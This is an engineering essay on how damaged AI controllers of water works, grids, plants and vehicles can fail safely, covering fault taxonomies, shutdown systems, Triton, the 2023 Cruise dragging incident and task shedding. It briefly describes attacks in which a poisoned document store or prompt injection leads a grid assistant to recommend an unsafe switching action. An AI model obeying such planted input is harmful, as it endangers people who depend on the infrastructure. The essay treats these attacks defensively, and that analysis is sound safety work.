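# Graceful degradation for AI controllers of critical infrastructure

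## What a damaged AI controller is, and the ways it can fail

Graceful degradation is the capacity of a system to lose some of its parts and keep working safely at a reduced level. Engineers have long designed for it in aircraft and power stations, and AI controllers now raise the same problem. An AI controller is a system with a learned model whose outputs change the set-points or actions of physical equipment. Engineers call the physical process under control the plant, whether it is a power grid, a water works or a car. An AI controller is damaged when a fault or tampering leaves it running but no longer fully trustworthy. This is a harder problem than a controller that has stopped working, because a damaged controller keeps issuing commands, some of which may be wrong, and the failure is harder to notice.

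In an invented example, an AI controller at a water works sets the dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and settle. It computes the dose from the temperature, acidity (pH), turbidity (cloudiness) and electrical conductivity of the incoming river water. The Hwaseong plant in South Korea has the same arrangement, which Shin (2025) describes in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* on behalf of the plant's owner, the state water company K-water. Software there sorts the raw water into one of ten types, applies a model suited to the conditions (with separate models for heavy rain, high turbidity and excess algae) and updates its predictions every one to five minutes.

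A storm could knock out the turbidity and conductivity sensors just as the river turns brown. If the dead sensors send nothing, the software can at least react to the gap. If they keep sending the last value from before the storm, the controller treats the water as normal and doses too little, and the dirt passes on to the filters. The operators could close the intake and supply the town from the tank of treated water while it lasts. They could leave the dosing to the controller and take away its other jobs, such as planning filter runs around electricity tariffs. Someone on shift could take over using laboratory tests and a reference table, as was done before the AI, but by Shin's account that method took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. The works could also have bought spare sensors beforehand, or installed a simple formula that gives a safe if wasteful dose.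 The right choice depends at least as much on the plant as on the software.

### The control loop and the place of AI in it

A control loop has four parts. A sensor measures something about the plant, a controller compares the measurement with a target (the set-point) and computes a correction, an actuator such as a valve or motor carries out the correction, and the plant responds, which changes the next measurement. This feedback lets a healthy loop correct its own small errors. If the sensor gives false readings, the loop can push the plant steadily in the wrong direction, because the readings never show the effect of each correction.

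Most plants stack several control loops. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe a heating network in a research factory in Darmstadt, with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an ordinary industrial computer, runs the inner loops, which sequence pumps and valves and hold temperatures. Every 180 seconds, the learned controller above it tells the PLC which machines to run and at what set-point, overriding the fixed rules that would otherwise apply. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves a permitted band (45 to 85 °C during production), the fixed rules take over again until the temperature recovers. Because the PLC sequences the valves, a damaged model in this position can run the wrong machine at the wrong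 time but cannot open the valves in the wrong order.

Engineers sort such arrangements by the Purdue model, a scheme of levels that runs from the machinery up to the office network. Their term for the computers that run physical processes is operational technology, or OT. In December 2025 CISA and ASD’s ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber-security agencies, published joint guidance with partners from five other countries that sets out established and potential uses of AI level by level:

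| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Control-room systems for one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
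| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of OT and office data |

Almost everything at levels 2 and 3 monitors or advises. The agencies place large language models mainly at the top, far from the machinery, and write that such models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. Gopali (2026) similarly calls hallucination (producing plausible falsehoods) an unacceptable safety liability in closed-loop control, and so pairs a language-model planner with a separate forecasting model.

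Process plants had already gone further than the table describes when it was published. The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa (2023) announced that the chemical company ENEOS Materials would formally adopt a controller based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a score. The controller had already run a distillation column for almost a year. By October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) had commissioned several such agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They directly control the removal of acid gas, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, then integrated them with the existing control system so that its safety functions could still be used.

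Water treatment offers the clearest examples of direct control. At Hwaseong the AI covers all eight treatment processes, from inlet valve openings to chlorine and ozone rates, and Shin counts 43 metropolitan plants in the national programme. Leaders of the American Water Works Association (AWWA) visited, and AWWA also describes AI controlling valves, dosing, filtration and energy use. The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System* reports that the Korean city announced full operation of AI coagulant dosing at one of its own plants from May 2025. The United States is at an earlier stage. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* announces a project that will test learned control of wastewater disinfection at full scale. Most of these accounts come from owners and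 vendors, which is a stronger reason to discount the savings they advertise than to doubt that the software moves the valves.

Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, praises the plant for adjusting to sudden turbidity after heavy rain without manual intervention. The sensors in the hypothetical case above fail in just those conditions.

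Grid operators mostly have a person decide whether to carry out what an AI model proposes. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations. In Hangzhou, an AI system drafts plans for rerouting power around an overloaded substation, and human dispatchers issue the orders (张, 张 and 张, *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*, 2026). Emerson, which supplies control systems to power and water plants, sells AI agents that act only with human approval (Emerson, 2026).

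The language model in Shenzhen's dispatch centre is closer to direct control. It checks switching orders in ten-odd seconds, where a dispatcher needed about 30 minutes, and this year it began to take part in "self-healing", the automatic restoration of supply after a fault, according to 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026). It also filters alarms, cutting the signals that a distribution dispatcher must watch from about 750 a day to under 50. The alarm filter changes no set-point, so it falls outside the definition of an AI controller. Damage to it could still matter a great deal, because it could hide the alarms a person needs to catch a bad command.

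### Kinds of damage

Hardware faults are the most familiar kind of failure. A memory cell can flip and change one of the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its output. A processor can also overheat and slow down.

Sensor faults matter more than their simplicity suggests, because AI controllers tend to have incomplete information even when every sensor works. Lademann and colleagues had three temperature sensors on each heat store and still could not determine accurately how much heat the active store held, because hot and cold water lie in layers. They add that typical industrial sites have fewer instruments than their research factory. A controller that loses one sensor therefore has few others to rely on. A false reading is usually worse than a missing one, because software can be written to react to a gap but will use a plausible false number in its calculations.

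Model drift can make a controller less effective without anything breaking, because the plant changes and the model does not. Boilers lose efficiency, owners add machines and energy suppliers change their prices, so a controller that suited the plant last year suits it a little less now. CISA and ASD's ACSC list model drift among the main risks of AI in OT and warn that changes to a production process can cause it.

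Inputs unlike the training data cause a similar loss all at once. K-water trains its process models on one to three years of operating data, so the data may not include a once-in-twenty-years flood. The Darmstadt trial gives some idea of how much worse a controller can perform outside its training conditions. In simulation, the learned controller's heat supply fell short of the target temperature by 0.9 K, compared with 1.1 K for the fixed rules. On the real network, its shortfall rose to 3.5 K, while the shortfall under the rules was again 1.1 K. The learned controller was also cheaper to run than the rules in simulation, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8, but cost more on the real network, at 8.6 against 8.3. The real runs lasted only three days each and began from different tank temperatures, so the exact sizes of these differences deserve little weight. Still, the controller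 did worse on the real network even though no component had failed and the team had calibrated its simulator against that network.

An attacker can tamper with an AI controller by routes that do not exist for a PLC with fixed rules. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, traces these routes through the "AI supply chain": training data, model weights, the document stores that a language model consults, cloud services and update channels. In its example, an attacker alters a document source used by a grid operator's AI assistant. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks procedurally normal, and a tired operator accepts it. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model treats text planted in its input as an instruction.

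The last kind of damage is the loss of network access or computing power. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some OT devices with built-in AI need an internet connection, and cloud services can add delay. A late command in a control loop can be wrong because it responds to a state the plant is no longer in. Systems vary enormously in how much delay they tolerate. A heating network on a 180-second cycle can tolerate a pause that would make a car run off the road.

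Any of these conditions except tampering can arise by accident, and an attacker can cause most of them deliberately. Accidental faults in separate components often occur independently, so a designer can argue that two at once are rare. An attacker can choose which faults occur together and when. During a storm, for example, an attacker can falsify both a sensor and the second sensor used to check it. Thapa and colleagues point out that compromising a shared supplier can also put the same defect into many organisations at once. Probability estimates that assume independent random failures are therefore unreliable for deliberate damage.

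### Exact terms for failing well and badly

For years, engineers loosely used terms such as fail-safe and fail-operational to describe how a system responds to a fault. Some automotive writers called a system fail-operational if it kept its full function after a fault, while others required only enough function to reach a stop. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) surveyed this usage and proposed definitions to replace it, based on whether a fault is present, whether the system is in a safe state, whether it still provides its function, and how well it does so.

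A safe state, in their definition, is a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". Let f stand for a combination of faults, which may contain one fault or several. The operability o(f) of the system then takes one of three values:

- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state while providing its specified functionality;
- o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state while not providing that functionality;
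- o(f) = −1 otherwise.

Where the function survives, a second comparison applies. Available performance, pₐ(f), is the performance that the system has left for its specified function. Nominal performance, pₙₒₘ, is what engineers expect of the same system without faults. The labels follow:

| Label | Condition | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | f is empty, o(f) = 1, pₐ(f) ≥ pₙₒₘ | No fault, full function, safe |
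| Fail-operational | o(f) = 1 and pₐ(f) ≥ pₙₒₘ | Function continues safely at nominal performance or better |
| Fail-degraded | o(f) = 1 and pₐ(f) < pₙₒₘ | Function continues safely below nominal performance |
| Fail-safe | o(f) = 0 | Function ceases; the system moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it safe |
| Fail-unsafe | o(f) = −1 | The system cannot maintain a safe state |

Every label except the first applies to a system only for a stated f, so calling a controller "fail-safe" is incomplete without saying which faults are covered. The same water works controller can earn different labels depending on the fault. If the turbidity sensor stops sending readings, the controller might dose cautiously from the other three, which is fail-degraded. If two sensors stop, it might close the intake, which is fail-safe. If one sensor sticks at a believable value, it might underdose all night,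 which is fail-unsafe. Stolte and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency follows the same rule for nuclear components, treating a component as fail-safe only for a given kind of failure and a given situation.

A label for a whole system would have to hold for every combination of faults, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional possible fault. Twenty possible faults give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, counting the one with no faults. Car makers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which reduces the list to twenty. This simplification is reasonable for accidental faults, but it leaves out the combinations an attacker would choose.

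A system and one of its parts can fail in different ways, as an example from Stolte and colleagues shows. In their steer-by-wire system, electronics alone turn the wheels, and two motors, A and B, add their torques on the same steering rack. Suppose, for illustration, that the car needs 10 units of torque in either direction. Motor A develops a fault, and a built-in mechanism stops it from exerting any torque. Motor A has stopped working in a defined condition, so its operability is 0 and it is fail-safe. If motor B can supply at least 10 units alone, the steering as a whole loses nothing that the application needs, and it is fail-operational. If motor B can supply only 6, and 6 is enough to drive safely, perhaps at lower speed, the steering is fail-degraded. If 6 is too little to drive safely, the steering is fail-unsafe, even though motor A is still fail-safe.

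A separate program can also rescue the main software. In their second example, an automated car's normal driving software continually passes an emergency path to a program called Safe Halt, which has its own obstacle detection. If a fault leaves the normal software unable to keep the car safe, its operability is −1. Safe Halt then steers the car along the stored path to a stop, and the operability of the driving system as a whole is 0. The selector, a small component that switches between the two programs, must itself be fail-operational.

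These definitions fit an AI controller less well than a steering motor. Stolte and colleagues assume that faults are discrete and distinguishable, and that the designers specified the system adequately and accounted for its technological limits. But drift is gradual, and a flood outside the training data is not a fault in this sense, because every part works as built. Stolte and colleagues leave cases outside their assumptions to future work, and doubt whether faults in real complex systems can practicably be sorted into discrete items. Nominal performance should also be measured on the plant. If the Darmstadt engineers had taken the figure from the simulator, their undamaged controller would have fallen below it from the start.

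Despite these gaps, a designer who uses the taxonomy has to write down which faults a safety claim covers and what performance remains when they occur, which no looser vocabulary requires.

### A safe state belongs to the plant

The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, whom Stolte and colleagues cite, treats the safe state as a property of the controlled object, not of the computer that controls it. The same fault could occur in three different plants. In each, the controller loses the measurement it uses to regulate the plant and sets all its outputs to zero, as it was designed to do.

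In a gas-fired furnace, zero output closes the fuel valve and the fire goes out. The owner loses a batch and perhaps some brickwork, but nobody is harmed, so o(f) = 0 and the response is fail-safe. In an aircraft at cruising height, zero output removes thrust or leaves the control surfaces without commands. The aircraft has no safe resting state until it is on the ground, so o(f) = −1 unless another system can fly it there. In a hospital, zero output from the electricity supply controller opens the breakers. This protects the wiring, but patients on ventilators are safe only if the ventilators have batteries and a generator starts before those run down. Both the batteries and the generator are outside the controller's boundary.

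The plants also differ in time to harm, which is how long a plant can go without correct control before damage or injury follows. For the hospital, it is roughly the life of the batteries. For the water works, it depends on the failure. After a stop, the town has until the tank runs low, but underdosed water may do harm sooner.

Harm also needs a definition. Stolte and colleagues take theirs from ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, which covers injury and damage to health but not damage to property. Under that definition, the furnace owner's lost batch is not harm. The operator of a grid or waterworks would have to count harm to the people who depend on the service, since an outage can injure them even if no equipment malfunctions. An automated vehicle that cannot finish a trip brings itself to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. This condition is not necessarily safe,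 since a car stopped in a fast lane may still pose an unacceptable risk.

Engineers can respond to a damaged controller in five broad ways. They can stop the process, if the plant has a safe state at rest and can reach it. They can shed tasks, so that the controller performs only the essential ones, at a reduced level. They can hand control to people, on site or remote, if those people can act before harm occurs. They can use redundancy, with enough spare sensors, computers or whole controllers to maintain full service when one is lost. Or they can replace the AI with a backup controller, a simple program that may run the plant less well but whose behaviour they have verified.

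## The case for stopping the process

Engineers at refineries and chemical plants have long guarded against damaged controllers without needing to diagnose the damage. They install a second system, called a safety instrumented system, whose only task is to stop the process. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches, and it acts when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, whether the controller that let this happen was a PLC or a learned model.

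At the invented water works, the equivalent would be a second turbidity meter on the filtered water, wired to a relay that closes the intake when the reading is too high. Even if a stuck river sensor kept the AI controller underdosing all night, the relay would close the intake once dirt came through the filters, because it uses neither that sensor nor the model.

### A system that needs nothing from the controller

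The valves in such a system usually move to a safe position when they lose power, an arrangement that engineers call de-energise to trip. In a furnace, current holds the fuel valve open against a spring. The shutdown system closes the valve by interrupting the current, and a cut cable, a blown fuse or a failed computer has the same effect. If the valve needed current to close, any of those faults could disable the shutdown unnoticed until it was needed. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German association of electrical manufacturers, treats de-energisation as a fundamental safety principle for machinery. It adds that after a dangerous failure nothing may restart automatically until someone has fixed the fault. The stop is therefore latched, so a controller with an intermittent fault cannot restart the plant when the fault temporarily clears.

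Engineers keep the AI controller out of the shutdown system partly because they cannot calculate how likely it is to fail. They rate a shutdown system by the probability that it will fail when needed, which they calculate from the failure rates of its parts. They have these rates for relays and pressure switches, but nobody has one for a model facing a flood unlike anything in its training data, or for deliberate attacks. Process-safety engineers therefore assume that the controller will eventually issue the worst command it can, and they base the safety claim on a device simple enough to test.

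Separation also protects people when the safety system fails, because the process must also fail before anyone gets hurt. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) quotes the American response team ICS-CERT as saying that safety systems do not directly control the process, so a degraded safety system will not make a healthy process malfunction.

The case for stopping the process assumes that the plant is safe when stopped. ZVEI makes this an explicit condition and rules out de-energisation where the loss of energy would itself create a hazard, for example by causing a clamp to release a tool.

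### Three ways to stop a machine

Cutting the power is only one way to stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, summarises. They differ in how much of the machine has to keep working during the stop:

| Category | Sequence | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power at once; the stop is uncontrolled | The switch that cuts the power, and any mechanical brake |
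| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut power | Drives and their controller, until the machine is at rest |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep power on | Drives, controller and standstill monitoring, for as long as the stop lasts |

The standard generally requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. It allows an exception where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and the machine monitors its own standstill.

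Real robots use more than one stop category. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compares three industrial arms and lists a variant of category 1 in which the arm must keep to its planned path while it slows down. One of the three, the UR10e, makes a category 0 stop only when it violates a limit or detects a fault. This division is sensible because a smooth stop is easier on the machine and its load in ordinary use, but it depends on the controller, which may no longer work properly after a fault.

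When an AI controller is damaged, a category 0 stop is the safest choice wherever the plant can tolerate it. In a category 1 stop, the drives or a PLC, not the model, should control the few seconds of braking.

### What extra channels buy and what they cost

A shutdown system can fail by doing nothing when the plant is in danger, or by stopping the plant when there is no danger, which engineers call a spurious trip. Engineers add channels, each a complete chain from sensor to switch, to reduce these failures. The number of channels that must agree before the plant stops determines which kind of failure becomes rarer.

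Suppose a channel has a dangerous undetected failure rate, λ, of 2 per million hours, counting failures that would prevent a trip and that only a test reveals. Technicians test the channel once a year, so the interval T is 8,760 hours. At a time t after the test, the probability that the channel has failed is about λt. This probability rises steadily from zero to λT, which is 0.0175, so its average over the year is λT/2, or about 0.0088. If the plant needs a trip at a random moment, the chance of not getting one is a little under 1 in 100.

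If either of two channels can stop the plant alone (one-out-of-two, or 1oo2), the system fails only when both have failed. The probability of this at time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the year, or about 0.0001. If two of three channels must signal a stop (two-out-of-three, or 2oo3), the system fails when any two have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is about 3(λt)², which averages (λT)², or about 0.0003.

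Spurious trips follow a different pattern. Suppose each channel gives false signals at a rate s, and a repair takes R hours. A single channel trips the plant at rate s, and a 1oo2 system does so at 2s because either channel can trip it. A 2oo3 system trips only if a second channel gives a false signal before the first is repaired, which happens at a rate of about 3s × 2s × R, or 6s²R. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that s is 10 per million hours and R is 24 hours.

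| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Spurious trip rate | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λT/2 = 0.0088 | s | 11 years |
| 1oo2 | (λT)²/3 = 0.0001 | 2s | 6 years |
| 2oo3 | (λT)² = 0.0003 | 6s²R | about 8,000 years |

The 8,000-year figure can't be taken literally because the formulas assume that channels fail independently. If one failure in ten had a cause common to both channels, the 1oo2 system would fail on demand roughly nine times as often as the table shows. But the ordering still explains why designers like 2oo3, which fails on demand three times as often as 1oo2 but nearly eliminates false alarms from single faults. Testing more often, every six months, would halve the probability of failure on demand for a single channel and quarter it for 1oo2 and 2oo3.

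Spurious trips add up in a large plant because it has many shutdown functions. One function may trip spuriously only once every six years, but 100 of them, each 1oo2 and with the rates above, would trip the plant 17 or 18 times a year. If each trip stopped production for three days, the plant would stand idle for more than 50 days a year. ZVEI adds that in linked factories a fault in one safety function can halt production at another site.

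ZVEI warns that unwanted downtime also gives people a reason to tamper with the safety equipment, and I think this matters more than the lost output.

If operators switch off a one-out-of-two (1oo2) system for 88 hours a year, or 1% of the time, its average probability of failure rises from 0.0001 to about 0.01, which is worse than that of a single channel they never bypass.

A shutdown system does not make a damaged controller harmless. The accident rate is roughly the rate at which the plant needs an emergency shutdown multiplied by the probability that the shutdown fails. If an undamaged controller lets the plant reach its limit once in ten years, a single-channel shutdown system allows about one accident in 1,100 years. If damage to the controller raises that to once a year, the interval falls to about 114 years. The shutdown system gives people time to find the damage, but they still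 have to look for it.

### Triton, an attack on the shutdown system itself

In 2017, intruders gained access to the safety controllers of a refinery in the Middle East. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute and others installed malware, now known as Triton, on a safety system made by Schneider Electric. The intruders meant the refinery to run unsafely while appearing normal, but the malware caused a fault, and the safety system carried out two automatic emergency shutdowns.

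The controllers contain redundant processing units, and they began a safe shutdown when the application code in those units failed a validation check, according to a statement by the security firm FireEye reproduced in CircleID's *Triton cyberattack causes disruption to critical infrastructure* (2017). The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the failure to bugs in the malware. The refinery was out of action for several days, according to CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*.

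Much of this supports the process-safety engineer. The controllers stopped because their code no longer matched. They did not have to recognise an attack or distinguish one from a broken chip. The shutdown led investigators to the malware, and the FBI credits the shutdown with preventing the attack from reaching its full effect.

The same facts weaken the claim that the shutdown system is separate. According to the FBI, the intruders moved from the office network to the control network and then to the safety system, where the malware gave them complete remote control. They failed because of their own programming errors. A better-written version might have passed the check and left the controllers unable to trip. The probability of failure on demand would then have been 1, regardless of the result from the voting formulas. ICS-CERT's reassurance about degraded safety systems came with a warning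 that such malware could be very damaging when combined with other malware that disturbs the process. A tampered AI controller could cause that disturbance.

Stopping the process also does not identify what went wrong. According to the FBI, intruders used Triton in June and again in August. If the first shutdown came in June, as seems likely, it did not expose them in time to prevent a second attempt.

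The FBI recommends stricter separation through measures that include an isolated network for the safety system, locked cabinets, and a one-way gateway for any program that needs the system's data. An AI controller could read the shutdown system's measurements through such a gateway but would have no way to change its limits. The incident shows that operators cannot rely on separation that exists only in the design drawings, though a single case cannot establish how often stopping by default defeats an attack.

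### Stopping a car

For an automated vehicle, the equivalent of the safe stop is the minimal risk condition, but the risk that remains need not be minimal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that SAE J3016, which defines the term, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope. Stolte and colleagues note that under another industry document, ISO/TR 4804, a fail-safe driving system should reach a minimal risk condition in addition to a safe state. This makes sense only if a car can reach one without the other.

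On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructs what followed from the technical report that the engineering firm Exponent wrote for the company's investigation:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
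| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to rest |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, which orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest for good |

It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). The law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission gives the same distance. She survived with severe injuries.

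Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, but the car still misinterpreted the collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's findings: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong. It classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after one.

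The car had already stopped, and it dragged the pedestrian only when its software moved it again to reach a minimal risk condition. The software was looking for a better place to stop, using the same perception that had just lost track of the pedestrian. A latched stop would have kept the car where it was. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from the remote assistance staff before moving. They were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

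A crude limit, of the kind a process-safety engineer would recognise, ended the dragging. The car never identified the person underneath it, but it detected that a wheel was slipping and stopped. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The degraded mode was supposed to trigger an immediate stop, but it slowed the car gradually over three seconds.

Standing still would not have made the scene safe. When the car finally came to rest, a tyre was on the woman's leg. Cruise was already in dispute with the city over cars that obstructed traffic and emergency crews, and a fleet that stopped at every bump would obstruct them more. The crash therefore supports a narrower rule than always stopping. After a collision, a car should stay put unless someone or something other than the system that misjudged the collision confirms that it is safe to move.

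### Machines that fall when they stop

Robotics researchers raised a more basic objection in 2026, that stopping can itself be dangerous. *Physical AI* notes that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, and that cutting the power may release a load. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no response is safe for every machine. An immediate stop can be hazardous while a robot is balancing, carrying something or touching a person, and a controlled retreat or a safe unloading may be better.

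Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, show where the conventional method fails. They start from a Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop, in which two contactors (heavy-duty switches) cut the power. Its calculated rate of dangerous failure is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one in 15,500 years. Their own cell uses a walking humanoid robot, which would fall if its power were cut, so a wireless link and the robot's balancing software replace the contactors. The calculation cannot be completed for this design because nobody has established a failure rate for the balancing software.

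In tests that interrupted the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, it reached a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since 12 successes out of 12 are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 5. The robot also can't stop instantly, because it has to put down any raised foot before it can stand still, and braking too hard can topple it. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds. The relevant standard assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so the light curtain that triggers the stop must be at least 1.76 metres from the hazard, in a cell that measures 3 metres by 1.5.

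Defenders of stopping can reply that these machines should still stop, but need a different stop sequence. A robot holding a load can put it down first, and a walking robot can finish its step and stand. The stop can still be latched, as in the cell that Ding and colleagues built, where an operator must acknowledge every stop before motion resumes. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their sequence to a category 1 stop. The machinery standards never required a power cut in every case, and ZVEI's clamp is an older example of the same exception.

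Two other projects are working on the sequence itself. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a fallback controller that keeps the robot balanced while it stops, and a learned monitor that estimates whether a stop would succeed from the robot's current state. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds the option of a controlled fall when a stop would fail, such as during a fast run, because falling may do less harm than trying to force the robot to stay upright. Its stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starts, which were deliberately unlike the training data. That is impressive for robotics but still poor for a shutdown system, since the 3.6% failure rate is about four times that of the single channel left untested for a year in the arithmetic above.

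The reply works well for loads, because a brake that springs shut when the power fails holds a weight without any software. It works less well for balance. A furnace stays off without energy or computation, but a standing robot stays up only while its balancing software works, and that software may be the damaged part. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* would set rules for such machines, but it was still a committee draft in June 2026.

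Many AI controllers of infrastructure have to maintain something continuously, such as the pressure in a water main or the supply to a hospital, so the timing of a stop matters. If a waterworks closes its intake while its tank of treated water is nearly full, the operators have hours to find the fault. If it closes the intake when the tank is already low, the town will soon lose its water.

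## The case for shedding tasks and running at reduced capacity

Engineers who favour shedding tasks argue that most faults remove only part of a controller's ability, so a full stop takes away service that could have continued safely. In the storm example, closing the intake would stop all treatment, although the controller has lost only two of its four river sensors. It can still set the chlorine dose, operate the filter valves and track the tank level, because those jobs use other instruments. These engineers aim for a fail-degraded system and decide beforehand which jobs it will drop first.

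### Choosing what to drop before a fault

Much of the theory comes from aircraft, where one computer may run both flight control and a less important display. Vestal (2007), in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, addressed the difficulty of proving that every task on such a computer meets its deadline. The proof requires the longest time each task can take, which nobody knows exactly. An analysis strict enough for a safety certifier gives a much larger figure than repeated measurement does. Vestal gave each task several worst-case times, one for each level of assurance, and checked each deadline using the figures for that task's own level. Flight control must therefore meet its deadline even on the most pessimistic figures, while the display must do so only on the ordinary ones.

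*Response-Time Analysis for Mixed Criticality Systems* (Baruah, Burns and Davis, 2011) added a rule for shedding tasks. The computer starts with all tasks running. If a task uses up its ordinary time allowance without finishing, the computer switches to a second mode and drops every low-criticality task.

Suppose an important task must finish within 10 milliseconds. It normally needs 2 ms of processor time, but the strict analysis allows for 6. A minor task needs 3 ms in every 5, and it goes first when both are waiting because its deadline is shorter. On an ordinary cycle, the minor task runs from 0 to 3 ms and the important one from 3 to 5. If the important task has not finished by then, the computer drops the minor one. The latest finishing time for the important task is

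R* = C(HI) + ⌈R(LO)/T⌉ × C = 6 + ⌈5/5⌉ × 3 = 9 ms,

where C(HI) is the important task's pessimistic running time, R(LO) is when it normally finishes, and T and C are the minor task's period and running time. The brackets mean rounding up. If the minor task kept running, it would occupy the processor again from 5 to 8 ms, and the important task would have received only 4 of its 6 ms by the deadline.

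A processor that overheats and slows down creates the same shortage, because every task then takes longer. Suppose four tasks at the water works use 95% of a healthy processor, and a fault cuts its capacity to 60% of normal:

| Task, in falling order of importance | Share of healthy processor | Total if kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coagulant dosing | 20% | 20% | Kept |
| Chlorine dosing and filter valves | 30% | 50% | Kept |
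| Planning of filter runs | 25% | 75% | Dropped |
| Maintenance forecasts | 20% | 70%, without the planning task | Dropped |

Ten points of capacity remain idle. A designer could use them to run the planning task at 40% of its usual rate, but that would leave no margin. Even the two essential tasks need a further check, because they now occupy 50/60, or 83.3%, of the slower processor. If the task with the shorter period always runs first, Liu and Layland (1973) guarantee that two tasks will meet their deadlines only when they use up to 82.8% of the processor. These two may well still meet theirs, but the designer has to show it with a calculation like the one above.

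### Load shedding on a power grid

Grid operators have long applied the same idea to their customers. When generation falls short of demand, the spinning generators make up the difference from their own motion, so they slow down and the grid's frequency drops below 50 Hz. The initial rate of fall is about

50 × ΔP / 2H hertz per second,

where ΔP is the shortfall as a fraction of rated power and H is the inertia, the stored energy of motion divided by rated power. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) gives an estimate of 2.19 to 2.69 seconds for H in Spain and Portugal on the day of their 2025 blackout. With H at 2.5 seconds, a 10% shortfall lowers the frequency by 1 Hz every second until something responds. Spanish rules require generators to stay connected only down to 47.5 Hz, so an isolated grid would have about two and a half seconds.

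Under-frequency load shedding acts within that time. Relays in substations measure the frequency and disconnect whole districts when it falls below fixed thresholds, without waiting for a person or a central computer. The European Union's 2017 network code on emergency and restoration requires the countries of Continental Europe to begin at 49.0 Hz with 5% of national load. By 48.0 Hz they must have disconnected 45%, plus or minus 7 percentage points, in at least six steps of no more than 10% each. If the six steps are equal, each removes 7.5% of the load. Two steps would then cover a 10% shortfall and leave 85% of the load connected.

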